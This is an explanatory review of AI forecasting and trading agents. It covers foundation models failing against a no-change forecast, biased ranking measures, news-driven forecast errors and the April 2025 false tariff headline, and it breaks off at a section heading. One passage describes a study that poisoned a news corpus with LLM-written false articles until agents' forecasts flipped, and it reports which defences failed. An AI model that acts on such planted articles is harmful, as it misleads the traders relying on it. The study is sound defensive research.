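The no-change forecast is always zero, so its total error is the total size of the moves. A ratio below 1 means the model was more accurate. For example, if the price moves by +10, −6, +4 and −8 points and a model forecasts +5 each time, its errors are 5, 11, 1 and 13, or 30 in total. The sizes of the moves add up to 28, so the ratio is 30/28, or 1.07, although the model got the direction right half the time.

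A forecast with no information cannot beat the no-change forecast on average, and larger uninformed forecasts do worse. If the model forecasts a rise of 5 points and the price moves 10 points in a random direction, the error is 5 or 15, which averages 10, the same as for no change. If the price moves only 2 points, the error is 3 or 7, which averages 5, compared with 2 for no change. A large forecast therefore loses accuracy whenever the market is quiet, and it needs information about direction to make up for the loss.

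### No combination beat the no-change forecast

The test covered 160 combinations of five models, four inputs, four horizons and two markets. To pass, a combination needed a ratio of 0.995 or less, with a 95% interval entirely below 1. None passed, and every interval lay entirely above 1. The lowest ratio was 1.007, from Chronos-2 with returns as input, on the S&P contract at the 5-minute horizon.

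With so many attempts, one or two might have looked good by luck, so the plan included a test of whether the best of a group of forecasts beats the benchmark by more than chance would produce. The *p*-value was 1.000 in both markets, the weakest possible evidence of skill. In the second test set, Upadhyay ran only the first three inputs, and none of those 120 combinations beat the no-change forecast either. Their ratios ranged from 1.011 to 2.04.

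Changing the input mostly changed the size of the forecasts. Giving the models returns instead of prices brought the 5-minute errors closer to those of the no-change forecast, but at 30 minutes and beyond it made four of the five models worse. The volume clock produced the most extreme failures because the models had to forecast hundreds of steps ahead, far more than they were built for, so this is weak evidence about volume clocks in general.

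Upadhyay also gave the same transformed returns to a ridge regression, a linear formula whose weights are fitted to past data and kept small. The regression scored between 0.994 and 1.002, and none of the 80 foundation-model combinations that used the two return inputs improved on it.

The less information a forecast contains, the less it should vary. Wan and colleagues prove that, when a forecast is scaled as well as possible, the ratio of its spread to the spread of the outcomes equals its correlation with them. At a correlation of 0.05, which gives the 51.6% hit rate worked out earlier, forecasts should vary only one-twentieth as much as returns. In the futures test, Upadhyay rescaled the forecasts made from returns by the factor that fitted best in hindsight. The best ratios then fell to between 0.9965 and 1.002, still short of the pass mark, and the rescaled forecasts contained almost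 no information about direction.

### Kronos, a model trained only on market data

One possible explanation is that general models have seen too little financial data. Kronos is a direct test of that idea, because its developers trained it on more than 12 billion price and volume records from 45 exchanges. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Kronos* that the model's RankIC for price forecasts was 93% higher than that of the best general foundation model. The absolute values were still low, at 0.025 for prices and 0.062 for returns in the small version of Kronos.

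On the Nasdaq contract, the small version of Kronos had an error ratio of 1.72 in 2023 and 2024 data. Its forecasts varied about 1.5 times as much as the actual moves. Kronos makes each forecast by simulating 20 possible price paths, and on average about 18 of them pointed the same way. An agent that treated this agreement as a sign of confidence would have bet heavily on forecasts with no measurable skill.

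Upadhyay also trained a version from scratch on Nasdaq futures data. Its ratio was 1.10, or 1.079 after tuning, which was much better than the original's but still worse than forecasting no change. Fine-tuning the ready-made model, which means continuing its training on new data, raised the ratio to 1.99. The study did not test the two larger versions of Kronos, although Shi and colleagues found that accuracy improved with size.

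### Measures that made the forecasts look good

The same forecasts scored well on several common measures, and each time a simple comparison explains why.

The correlation between forecast and actual prices was above 0.9996 for every model, but the no-change forecast scored higher, at 0.99991 for the Nasdaq contract at 30 minutes. Almost all of the correlation comes from knowing the current price, which every forecast starts from. With the index at 20,000, the median 30-minute move is about 25 points, while the level changes by thousands of points over two years.

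**Ranking times within a day.** RankIC usually compares many stocks at one time. With a single contract, one can instead rank the times of one day by forecast and by the return that followed, then correlate the two rankings. At 30 minutes, Kronos scored +0.188 on this measure, while a one-line rule that bets on the price returning to its average over the last 400 minutes scored +0.348. At 120 minutes, the rule scored +0.604. When Upadhyay ranked the forecasts from all days together, Kronos and the rule both scored slightly below zero.

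The daily version rewards bets on reversal even when prices are random. Suppose the price is 100 at 10:00 and a coin toss moves it up or down by 1 in each of the next two hours. The rule makes one forecast at 10:00 and another at 11:00, and its forecast is lower for the hour that starts at the higher price.

| Price at 10:00, 11:00 and 12:00 | Hour the rule prefers | Hour with the better return | Ranking |
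|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 101, 102 | First | Equal | Tie |
| 100, 101, 100 | First | First | Right |
| 100, 99, 100 | Second | Second | Right |
| 100, 99, 98 | Second | Equal | Tie |

The rule is right in two cases and never wrong, even though nobody can predict a coin toss. The first toss decides the outcome of the 10:00 forecast and also sets the price on which the 11:00 forecast depends. If the price rises in the first hour, the rule lowers its second forecast, which makes the first one look good by comparison. But a trader at 10:00 doesn't yet know how the two forecasts will compare.

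Upadhyay derives the size of this effect for the simplest such rule, which forecasts minus the current price. With *n* forecasts a day, each for the next step, and a variance of σ² per step, the expected covariance within a day is σ²(*n* − 1)/(2*n*), even though the true covariance between each forecast and the move that follows it is zero. The expected covariance is σ²/4 for the two forecasts in the table and approaches σ²/2 as *n* grows.

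To measure the effect on real prices, Upadhyay kept the size of every one-minute return in the Nasdaq data but chose its direction at random, and repeated this 200 times. The reversal rule still scored +0.331 on average at 30 minutes, about 95% of its score on the real data. Kronos's forecasts had a correlation of 0.857 with the rule's, so Kronos's good score probably has the same cause.

Shi and colleagues used a different measure for their headline result. It correlates the forecast path with the actual path over the steps of a single forecast, and Upadhyay found no such bias in it in simulations. However, the no-change forecast is a flat line, so its correlation with any path is undefined and the measure cannot score the most important benchmark.

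**Volatility.** Models can often predict the size of price moves even when they cannot predict the direction, because turbulent periods tend to last. One model, Moirai 2.0 with volatility-adjusted returns at 5 minutes, passed the preregistered test. It beat HAR, a standard regression that predicts volatility from its past averages, with a forecasting loss 2.9% lower on the Nasdaq contract and 1.9% lower on the S&P contract.

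However, the volatility adjustment uses a weighted average of past squared returns, in which recent minutes count most. This average, used alone as the forecast, beat HAR by 4.5% and 3.2%. Moirai was therefore about 1.5% worse than a number already contained in its input. A developer who compared Moirai only with HAR would have chosen a large network over a one-line formula that forecast slightly better.

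Kronos also forecast the next session's direction once a day. On the Nasdaq contract, these forecasts had a rank correlation of +0.116 with the actual returns over 349 sessions (*p* = 0.015). Trading one small contract on them earned $4,682 after costs, while buying every day earned $13,587. In the second test set, the correlation was −0.008. The S&P forecasts passed both the statistical and the trading test in that set, but this was one of four results that Upadhyay checked, and the main Nasdaq test had already failed.

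### Placebo data and planted patterns

A forecast can fail because the data contains no predictable pattern or because the model can't detect one that exists. Upadhyay ran two controls to distinguish between these explanations.

The first control gave the models placebo windows, which are stretches of real one-minute data with the direction of each return chosen at random. These series are as volatile as the real ones but contain no directional pattern. The models still forecast moves between 0.92 and 1.14 times as large as on real data, and their errors were the same size. An agent therefore cannot use the size of such a forecast to decide whether to trade on it.

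For the second control, Upadhyay again kept the real sizes of the returns but planted a pattern by making each minute repeat the direction of the previous minute with a set probability. The directions are random at 50%, while at 80% the pattern is far stronger than anything a trader could expect to find in a liquid market.

| Planted pattern, 80% repetition | Error ratio | Rank correlation with the outcome |
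|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes: five foundation models | 0.949 to 0.98, one at 1.0003 | 0.19 to 0.29 |
| 5 minutes: forecaster that knows the pattern | 0.914 to 0.927 | 0.33 to 0.36 |
| 30 minutes: Chronos-2 and TiRex | 1.07 to 1.12 | 0.03 |
| 30 minutes: forecaster that knows the pattern | 0.988 to 0.990 | 0.13 to 0.15 |

At 5 minutes the models achieved roughly a third to half of the possible reduction in error, so they can use a strong short-term pattern without any training on it. At 30 minutes the two models Upadhyay tested did worse than a forecast of no change, and their forecasts had almost no correlation with the outcome.

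Part of this decline follows from the pattern itself. At 80% repetition, the expected direction is multiplied by 0.6 with each further minute. If all one-minute moves had the same size, the predictable part of the next 5 minutes would be 0.6 + 0.6² + … + 0.6⁵, or about 1.4 moves. Over 30 minutes it would be only 1.5 moves, while the unpredictable part would be about three times as large as over 5 minutes. The best possible correlation therefore falls from about 0.38 to 0.14, close to what the informed forecaster achieved. The foundation models' correlation fell much further, to 0.03.

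TiRex and Chronos-2 had more trouble with weaker patterns. With 70% repetition at 5 minutes on the Nasdaq contract, neither passed the full detection test in any of the 11 simulated series, while ridge regression passed in 9. Ridge had an advantage because it had learned from series with the same planted pattern, but the result still suggests that a small model fitted to the right data can forecast better than a large general one.

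### What the futures test cannot exclude

When the chance of repetition in the planted patterns was below about 60%, even the forecaster given the pattern rarely passed the detection test with 2,000 forecasts. Any real pattern in these markets is probably weaker than that, so the test could have missed it.

The profit estimates are just as uncertain. Upadhyay calculated the gain per trade from buying when a model forecast a rise, selling short when it forecast a fall, and closing the position at the end of the forecast horizon. In 60% of the Nasdaq combinations and 29% of the S&P ones, the upper end of the 95% interval was above the trading cost, so a profitable signal remains possible in those cases. Only 3 of 80 Nasdaq combinations and 4 of 80 S&P ones had an interval entirely above zero, about as many as chance would produce.

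The models received only prices and volume, so the study does not show whether news or records of who was buying and selling would have helped. It covers two closely related US contracts, and only Kronos had extra training on market data. Some foundation models have done better at a different task, ranking hundreds of stocks against each other.

### Where gains appeared in stock returns

Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, forecast next-day returns for US stocks from 2001 to 2023. They compared ready-made models, fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch on financial data, retraining each year on only the data available by then. The benchmark was CatBoost, a widely used method that combines many small decision trees.

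Each day, a simulated portfolio bought the 10% of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the 10% with the lowest. The table gives results for models that received 512 days of past returns. A negative *R*² means that forecasting zero for every stock would have given a smaller squared error. Large and small stocks are the top and bottom quarters by market value.

| Model | *R*² | Sharpe ratio, all stocks | Large stocks | Small stocks |
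|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.03% | 6.39 | 0.16 | 12.69 |
| Chronos, ready-made | −1.37% | 2.92 | −0.09 | 7.95 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | −1.89% | −0.32 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Smaller Chronos, trained from scratch on US returns | −0.59% | 5.42 | 0.82 | 10.99 |

Training on financial data from the start helped a great deal, but fine-tuning a general model did not. Adding more data helped further. A small TimesFM model trained on global returns and monthly company data, such as value and profitability, reached a Sharpe ratio of 7.62, higher than CatBoost's. Replacing the company data with artificial series unrelated to finance gave 7.07, so most of that improvement apparently came from the amount and variety of the data.

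The performance of the ready-made models also depended heavily on how much history they received. With only five days of returns, the ready-made Chronos had a Sharpe ratio of −3.99, so its ranking of stocks was informative but reversed. Rahimikia and colleagues suggest that the model forecast that recent price moves would continue, while daily stock returns tend to reverse. An agent that called the model with a short history would have bought the wrong stocks, with no warning in the output.

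A model can have large errors and still choose stocks well if it ranks them in a useful order. Toto, another ready-made model, got the size of the stocks' returns badly wrong, with an *R*² of −110.78%, but its ranking was useful enough to give a Sharpe ratio of 6.10. The flaw in the daily ranking of a single contract does not explain this result, because all the forecasts in one ranking cover the same day. The gain Wan and colleagues got from rewarding a network for ranking stocks correctly also appeared in all 12 further network designs they tested.

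But these gains are before trading costs, and the portfolios trade every day. Most of the profit came from small stocks, which are expensive to trade and hard to sell short. When Rahimikia and colleagues deducted 0.2% a day from the portfolio, the Sharpe ratio fell to −0.47 for CatBoost and −2.00 for the Chronos model trained from scratch. The best foundation model in the comparison had a Sharpe ratio of 0.06 after the deduction. This deduction is harsh because it also charges for positions that the portfolio kept. The yearly results also weakened towards 2023 for every type of model, including CatBoost.

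The evidence for single stocks is thinner. In *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026) forecast the daily returns of five large US companies over the next 20 trading days. Ready-made models beat networks trained on each stock's own history in 8 of 10 comparisons. But their improvement over a forecast of zero return was statistically significant in only two cases, Chronos on Amazon and Moirai 2.0 on Alphabet. Both *p*-values were 0.042, without adjustment for the number of comparisons.

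The Alphabet result is also suspiciously large. Moirai's average error was 22.9% lower than the zero forecast's. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin note that models typically explain less than 1% of the variance of daily stock returns, and explaining 1% would lower the average error by only about 0.5% if returns were normally distributed. With ten test windows of 20 days each, a 22.9% improvement is more likely to reflect luck or a problem in the test than skill that an agent could rely on.

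## When added news makes forecasts worse

Past prices gave the models in the futures test almost no information about which way prices would move, so developers usually give a trading agent news as well. News can contain facts that prices do not yet reflect, but it also contains speculation, old stories and falsehoods. Researchers mostly test how news affects forecasts by using yes-or-no questions, such as whether a share index will close above a certain level. People bet on many of the same questions in prediction markets such as Polymarket. A contract there pays $1 if the event happens, so its price serves as the market's estimate of the probability.

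### How a forecasting agent finds its news

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) used a common design in which the program starts with a question, some background and a date, then works through six steps.

1. The language model writes five search queries, and the program adds the question itself.
2. A search system fetches the 20 articles closest in meaning to the queries.
3. The model rates the relevance of each article from 1 to 6, and the program keeps up to ten articles rated 4 or higher.
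4. The model summarises each of these articles in a few bullet points.
5. The model reads the summaries, lists reasons for and against, and states a probability. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
6. The program takes the median, the middle one of the five probabilities, as the forecast.

If the five answers are 30%, 35%, 35%, 40% and 80%, the median is 35% and the average is 44%. Using the median therefore keeps one odd answer from skewing the forecast, but it doesn't help when an article is misleading, because all five answers rest on the same summaries.

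A test on past questions must also avoid leakage, and a date limit in the search is not enough. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, set such a limit, still received later articles, and had to remove them. Lu and Zhang dated each article by the day a web crawler collected it, because the articles' own publication dates ranged from 1995 to 2029.

### The Brier score

The Brier score measures the error of a probability forecast. If *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score for one question is (*p* − *y*)². For a forecast of 80%:

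- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The score for a set of questions is the average of the scores on each question, and lower is better. Anyone who answers 50% every time scores exactly 0.25, whatever the outcomes. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecast of 80% scores 0.16 on average, and any other forecast does worse.

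### Three ways in which news misled models

Karkar and Chopra collected about 10,000 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, covering January to July 2025. They filtered out trivial ones and tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on 150 of the rest, 25 in each of six subjects. All four models are well behind the best models of late 2026. Each model answered every question twice, once without news and once with up to ten news excerpts published before the question was created. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the four models.

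| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

News helped in some subjects and hurt in others, and the average over all six barely changed (64% without news, 62% with it). Each subject had 25 questions, so a single question moves a model's score in that subject by 4 points, and the differences are rough. GPT-5 was the only model whose accuracy did not fall in any subject when it received news. The other three lost between 2 and 4 points overall.

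The study also reports Brier scores, but some of them look wrong. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, yet its Brier score on them was 0.40. If a model's probability is on the same side of 50% as its answer, a correct answer scores at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1, so the average could be no higher than 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The calculation may have treated confidence in "no" as the probability of "yes" in some cases, so accuracy is the safer measure here.

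Karkar and Chopra read the models' reasoning and describe three recurring mistakes. The first is giving recent news too much weight. One question, from 11 June 2025, asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 two days later. Without news, the model put the chance at 34%. After seeing excerpts about the index returning to 6,000 and a bank raising its year-end target to 6,050, it raised its forecast to 54%. The index was not above 6,050 on that date.

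One wrong forecast at 54% proves little, and the news did give the model the index's current level, which was useful. But the model's estimate of a 45% to 55% chance that the index would rise 0.8% over two days was clearly too high. If the index is about as likely to rise as to fall, the chance of a rise that large must be below 50%. With typical daily moves of 1%, it is a little under 30%, so the forecast without news was closer.

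The second mistake is to trust rumours. One question from April 2025 was whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. After the model read reports of recent and possible increases, its probability rose from 12% to 42%, but tariffs did not exceed that level. Karkar and Chopra describe this as a change of answer from no to yes, but the full response in their appendix still answers no. The model became much less confident in the correct answer, which matters for an agent that sizes its bets by probability.

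In the third type, the meaning of a term shifts. The question "Will MATS applications open in March?" was about an academic programme. Without news, the model recognised the programme and gave a 58% chance that applications would open in March, which they did. The news search returned mostly articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model's forecast fell to 35%. All of those articles could have been accurate. A trading agent that searches for a company by a short name or ticker symbol runs the same risk.

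### Genuine articles and a rise in every forecast

Lu and Zhang tested smaller models on more questions. They took 500 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters, and searched 17.4 million news articles from June 2024 to September 2025. The models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes 3 (a version of Meta's Llama 3.1), have 7 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, which is very small by 2026 standards. In a stricter run, the researchers told Qwen that most such questions end in "no" and that coverage of a possible event is not evidence for it, and they limited it to at most five articles.

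| Forecaster | Brier score | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no news | 0.159 | 33% |
| Qwen with news | 0.250 | 49% |
| Qwen with news and stricter instructions | 0.184 | 39% |
| Hermes, no news | 0.192 | 42% |
| Hermes with news | 0.226 | 48% |
| 15% for every question | 0.127 | 15% |
| Prediction-market prices | 0.074 | – |

Only 15% of the events happened. A forecaster who knew just that rate could answer 15% every time and score 0.15 × 0.85² + 0.85 × 0.15², or about 0.127. Every version of the models did worse, with or without news. Qwen with news scored the same as a forecaster who always answers 50%.

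The news contained some information. Given one question that ended in "yes" and one that ended in "no", Qwen gave the first a higher probability 70.7% of the time without news and 72.2% with it. But the news also raised Qwen's forecasts overall, from an average of 0.33 to 0.49, although only 15% of the questions ended in "yes". Its average error therefore rose from 0.18 to 0.34. The average squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. The squared average error rose from 0.032 to 0.116, which accounts for about 0.083 of the 0.091 by which the score got worse.

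One likely reason is that journalists write about things that might happen and rarely report that nothing happened. A model that treats each relevant article as evidence that the event will happen will raise its forecast with every article it reads. In the runs with news, Qwen's average forecast was 20% when the search found no articles and 46% when it found three to five.

A trading agent that compared these biased forecasts with market prices would think most "yes" contracts were underpriced and buy them.

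### False articles

Lu and Zhang then added false articles, written by a language model, to their own copy of the news collection, without publishing any on the web. In the main test, the articles supported the answer "yes", and the researchers counted how often forecasts that had been below 50% rose above it. They also measured Qwen's rerun rate, as in the test on company filings, and tried articles that covered the topic evenly.

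| What changed | Eligible forecasts that crossed 50% |
|---|---|
| Nothing (second run) | 12% |
| Five balanced articles | 30% |
| One false article | 56% |
| Three false articles | 70% |
| Five false articles | 74% |
| Ten false articles | 89% |

The result for balanced articles shows again that almost any relevant text raised these forecasts. The share of forecasts that crossed the line was 44 percentage points higher with five false articles than with five balanced ones. The study did not test one balanced article on its own, so part of the 56% probably comes from the same general rise.

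One question was whether Tether, the company behind a widely used digital dollar, would become insolvent in 2025. The market price implied a 9% chance, and Qwen's forecast with genuine news was 15%. With five false articles about missing reserves, the forecast rose to 95%. Tether did not become insolvent, so the Brier score for this question worsened from 0.02 to 0.90. An agent that bought "yes" contracts based on the second forecast would have lost its whole stake.

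The publisher's name made almost no difference. When Lu and Zhang labelled the same five articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites or the most common publishers in the collection, the average forecast rose by 0.215, 0.212 and 0.214 respectively. The relevance check did not help either. The false articles scored 5.8 out of 6 on average and the genuine ones 3.4, because a text on exactly the right topic is very relevant even if it is false.

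Stricter filtering made this worse. The version of Qwen that kept at most five articles forecast better on genuine news, but false articles made up 3.7 of the 5 it kept, compared with 4.1 of 10 in the ordinary version. These false articles changed 77% of its eligible forecasts, slightly more than the 74% in the table.

When the false articles supported "no" instead, Qwen's Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.217. Its forecasts had been too high, so false evidence against the events brought them closer to the truth. A better score therefore doesn't prove that an agent's news was accurate.

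Other small models have reacted too little to news. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) paired forecasting questions with 1,613 news items and compared each model's forecast changes with those of human forecasters on Metaculus. The models, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, often changed their forecasts in the right direction but not by enough. They received a short news item, while Lu and Zhang's models read summaries of several articles, which may explain part of the difference. In both studies, the size of the change was a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

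### Three defences and their limits

Lu and Zhang tried three defences on the ordinary version of Qwen. The first accepted only the 2,000 most common publishers in the collection. This stopped all false articles from obscure sites and did not harm the forecasts on genuine news. It failed when a false article carried the name of an accepted publisher, because the publisher's name in a collection of web pages is only text that came with the article. Developers would need a check that an outsider can't fake, such as a digitally signed news feed.

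The second defence made a separate forecast from each article, plus one without any article, and took the median. Forecasts on genuine news improved from 0.250 to 0.222, because the model could no longer reach a high probability by adding up many articles. A single false article had little effect. With five, most of the separate forecasts were based on false articles, so the median usually was too, and 52% of eligible forecasts still crossed the line.

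The third defence was a filter that discarded the most predictable articles, because text by language models tends to be more predictable, word by word, than text by journalists. It removed every false article in the original set, along with 5% of the genuine ones. It missed most false articles with less predictable wording, and those still changed 67% of eligible forecasts.

Lu and Zhang recommend combining such checks with confirmation from independent sources and a comparison with market prices. Both additional steps would have been hard on 7 April 2025.

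### The false tariff headline of 7 April 2025

On 2 April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly all US trading partners, and share prices fell for several days. On the morning of 7 April, a false report that he might pause the tariffs sent the value of the S&P 500 up and down by trillions of dollars. Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*, and WTTW News' *How Actual 'Fake News' on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) describe most of these events. The market values are Dow Jones figures that appear in Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

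| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:30 | A Fox News presenter asks Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, about a 90-day pause. Hassett replies that "the president is going to decide" |
| 10:09 | Share prices are climbing |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with roughly 1,000 followers, posts that Trump is considering a 90-day pause for all countries except China, and names Hassett as the source |
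| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an X account with about 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, posts the same words |
| 10:14 | The website ForexLive warns that the source of the headline is unclear |
| 10:15 | Presenters on the business channel CNBC repeat the claim, and a banner on screen soon does too |
| 10:18 | The S&P 500 is worth $2.4 trillion more than at 10:08 |
| 10:19 | Reuters publishes the claim, citing CNBC |
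| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House press secretary calls it "fake news" |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X also denies it |
| 10:41 | The index has lost $2.5 trillion since 10:18 |
| 12:28 | Reuters formally withdraws its report |

Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* reports a total swing of 8% in about 30 minutes. The S&P 500 ended the day down only 0.2%, so the closing price reflects almost none of that swing.

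By 10:19, an agent searching the news could have found the claim on X, CNBC and Reuters. These reports would look like confirmation by several sources, but Reuters had relied on CNBC, whose presenters had picked up a headline they could not trace. An agent would have to know where each report came from before counting how many agreed. This is a problem for any method that weights sources by agreement, such as TrustTrade, covered in the next section.

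A check against market prices would have failed too. Czopek reports that the owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told the Wall Street Journal that the market's movement had made the headline seem credible. The claim was driving prices up, and the rise then looked like evidence that it was true. Lu and Zhang's comparison with market prices works only if the market has not already reacted to the same false report.

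Nobody has established where the headline began. Hammer Capital later wrote that trading desks had been sending it out since 10:09, two minutes before the account's own post. If so, the first buyers were reacting to something other than the posts on X. A supposed Goldman Sachs note with the headline circulated afterwards, but a bank spokesperson told NBC News that a search of its emails found no evidence that the note was authentic.

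It is also unclear how much automated trading contributed. NBC News reported that many investors use software that scans headlines for signals to buy or sell, and MacDailyNews' *Wild stock swings amplified by headline-driven algorithmic trading bots, thin liquidity* (2025) quotes a Bloomberg report that blames such programs and a shortage of willing buyers and sellers. Neither gives the share of trades made by such software. The speed of the rise fits this explanation, but people were also buying, and traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange cheered at 10:12.

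The evidence for the shortage is better. Global Trading's *S&P500 futures liquidity declined 90% at height of tariff turmoil* found that orders waiting to be filled close to the current price nearly vanished in the two weeks to 11 April. When few orders are waiting, each new order moves the price further. CME Group's *Reassessing liquidity beyond order book depth* argues that this measure alone exaggerates the problem, because trades moved prices by a reasonable amount for such a volatile market. CME runs the exchange where these futures trade, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

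The episode is also difficult to reproduce in a backtest. Walter Bloomberg deleted its post and Reuters withdrew its story, so an archive may now contain the correction without the original claim. A simulated agent that received the corrected version would avoid the mistake by using information that no agent had at 10:19.

On 9 April Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, but not China. A forecast made on 7 April that a pause would come within a week would have scored well, even if it rested entirely on the false headline.

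### What the strongest systems do with news

Results from small models and from a confused half-hour are weak evidence of how well the best systems use ordinary news. Metaculus runs regular tournaments, now called FutureEval, in which developers enter forecasting bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. The bots typically search the news, prompt a language model several times and combine the answers, much like Lu and Zhang's design.

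In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.935). The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The near-tie applies only to the best bots. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

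No team of bots that relies on news search could come this close to professionals if news made all language models as overconfident as it made Qwen2.5-7B. The rise in every forecast is therefore probably a weakness of small or older models, or of simple ways of using them, and news may not worsen a current system's forecasts by a similar amount. GPT-5's steady accuracy in Karkar and Chopra's test also supports this, though a gain of five questions out of 150 is weak evidence.

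The model seems to matter more than the choice of search service. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which draws on 11 analyses, reports that using one of the strongest available models mattered most, while no search provider gave bots a significant advantage. Still, in autumn 2025 bots with more research sources tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.42). Developers who add sources may also take more care over everything else, so the extra sources may not have caused the better scores.

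The tournament does not measure resistance to false articles, because its bots search a mostly honest web. A system that uses honest news well can still be misled by a convincing false article. Lu and Zhang did not test any large model. They cite an earlier benchmark, FutureX, in which fake websites misled more advanced research agents, but this evidence covers only five cases. The TradeTrap tests described later feed false news to an agent that places trades.

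Matching professional forecasters also doesn't guarantee a trading profit, because a trader has to do better than the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the results of ForecastBench, which gives its entrants the current market price along with each market question. By 11 August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and none had beaten those prices by more than chance could explain. On this evidence, an agent that reads the news and then moves its forecast away from the market price is more likely to add an error than to correct one.

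## Weighing sources that disagree: the TrustTrade experiments

The sources that a trading agent reads often conflict. A company may report record profits while its share price falls and people on social media predict a product recall. Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) note in *When Agents Trade* that news feeds from different providers frequently repeat or contradict each other. For their trading contest, they merged the duplicates and had people check samples of the result.

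Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTTRADE*, argue that language-model agents handle conflicting sources badly because they take whatever they retrieve as fact and treat all sources as equally informative, a problem the researchers call uniform trust. People filter their sources and check them against each other. Their TrustTrade system imitates this by keeping mainly the information on which several models agree.

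### More sources, worse trades

TrustTrade builds on *TradingAgents* (2024), a framework that copies the division of labour in a trading firm. Before changing anything, Li and colleagues tested a standard pipeline of this kind, with GPT-4o-mini in every role:

1. Analysts report on the share price, the company's fundamentals (figures such as earnings and market value), news, and social-media sentiment.
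2. A researcher combines the reports.
3. A trader decides whether to buy, sell or hold.
4. A risk manager reviews the decision.

The researchers stopped the pipeline at different stages, varied its sources, and let it trade Apple, Alphabet and Nvidia shares in the first quarter of 2024. When the analysts' output decided the trades, price data alone gave an average return of 33.1% with a maximum drawdown of 9.1%. Adding fundamentals, news and sentiment lowered the return and raised the drawdown. With a trader in the pipeline and all sources combined, the return was 13.6% and the drawdown 5.0%. The risk manager made no consistent difference, so the researchers dropped it.

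Three stocks in one quarter are a small sample, and other studies that removed sources found different effects. In *StockBench* (2025), returns fell when the researchers removed news and then fundamentals. *Toward Expert Investment Teams* (2026) tested a system that gives each agent fine-grained tasks. Removing its technical price analysis agent lowered the Sharpe ratio by 0.40 to 0.66 in four of five settings, while removing its news agent raised the ratio in all five. Wang found no measurable effect from changing the headlines. Removing them changed returns by −0.3 percentage points on average, and giving each stock another company's headlines changed returns by −2.2 points. Both uncertainty ranges included zero.

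### How people used the same information

Li and colleagues also asked 19 students and faculty members at Harvard to trade the three stocks in a simulation. Each trading day, the participants saw a 30-day price history, then fundamentals, technical indicators, news and sentiment. At every step they chose to buy, sell or hold and rated the reliability of what they had seen. At the end of the day they named the most influential and the most reliable source.

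Price history came first by a wide margin. Participants also gave fundamentals and market indicators more time and confidence than news and sentiment. Their early choices usually matched their final trades, whereas the models often reversed their decisions at the last step.

The design may have produced part of this pattern. Participants always saw price history first, so it could shape every later choice. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reports they read, and people may discount a machine's news summary more than a newspaper. The participants are also a modest standard to copy, because their returns were moderate and their Sharpe ratios were close to zero.

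### Testing equal trust directly

Removing a source shows whether the agent trades better without it, but not how much weight the model gave it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) measured that weight in *What Counts as Evidence?*, using invented scenarios in which two sources make conflicting claims. One source was right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers asked each model to say which source had the better record and, in a separate request, to choose which claim to support. They then swapped the two records and measured how much the model's choices changed. The table shows results for six of the 13 models on the 300 most closely matched scenarios.

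| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models could tell which source was better, but only some acted on it. It is fair to say that GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B trusted the sources equally in this test, but GPT-6 Sol did not. The prompt also made a difference. When the researchers restated the relevant facts and added a rule for weighing them, the effect of the swap on an older Qwen model rose from 1 to 64 points. A developer might get part of TrustTrade's benefit by adding a few sentences to the prompt, although real headlines don't come with a record of how often their source was right.

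Smaller models also distinguish between types of source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting claims about invented people, companies and places. Most models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social-media users. But when the prompt contained the social-media user's claim twice, all 13 favoured it over the government's. The repeated copy named the same user, so it added no evidence. Duplicates in a news feed could have the same effect on a trading agent.

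### How TrustTrade scores agreement

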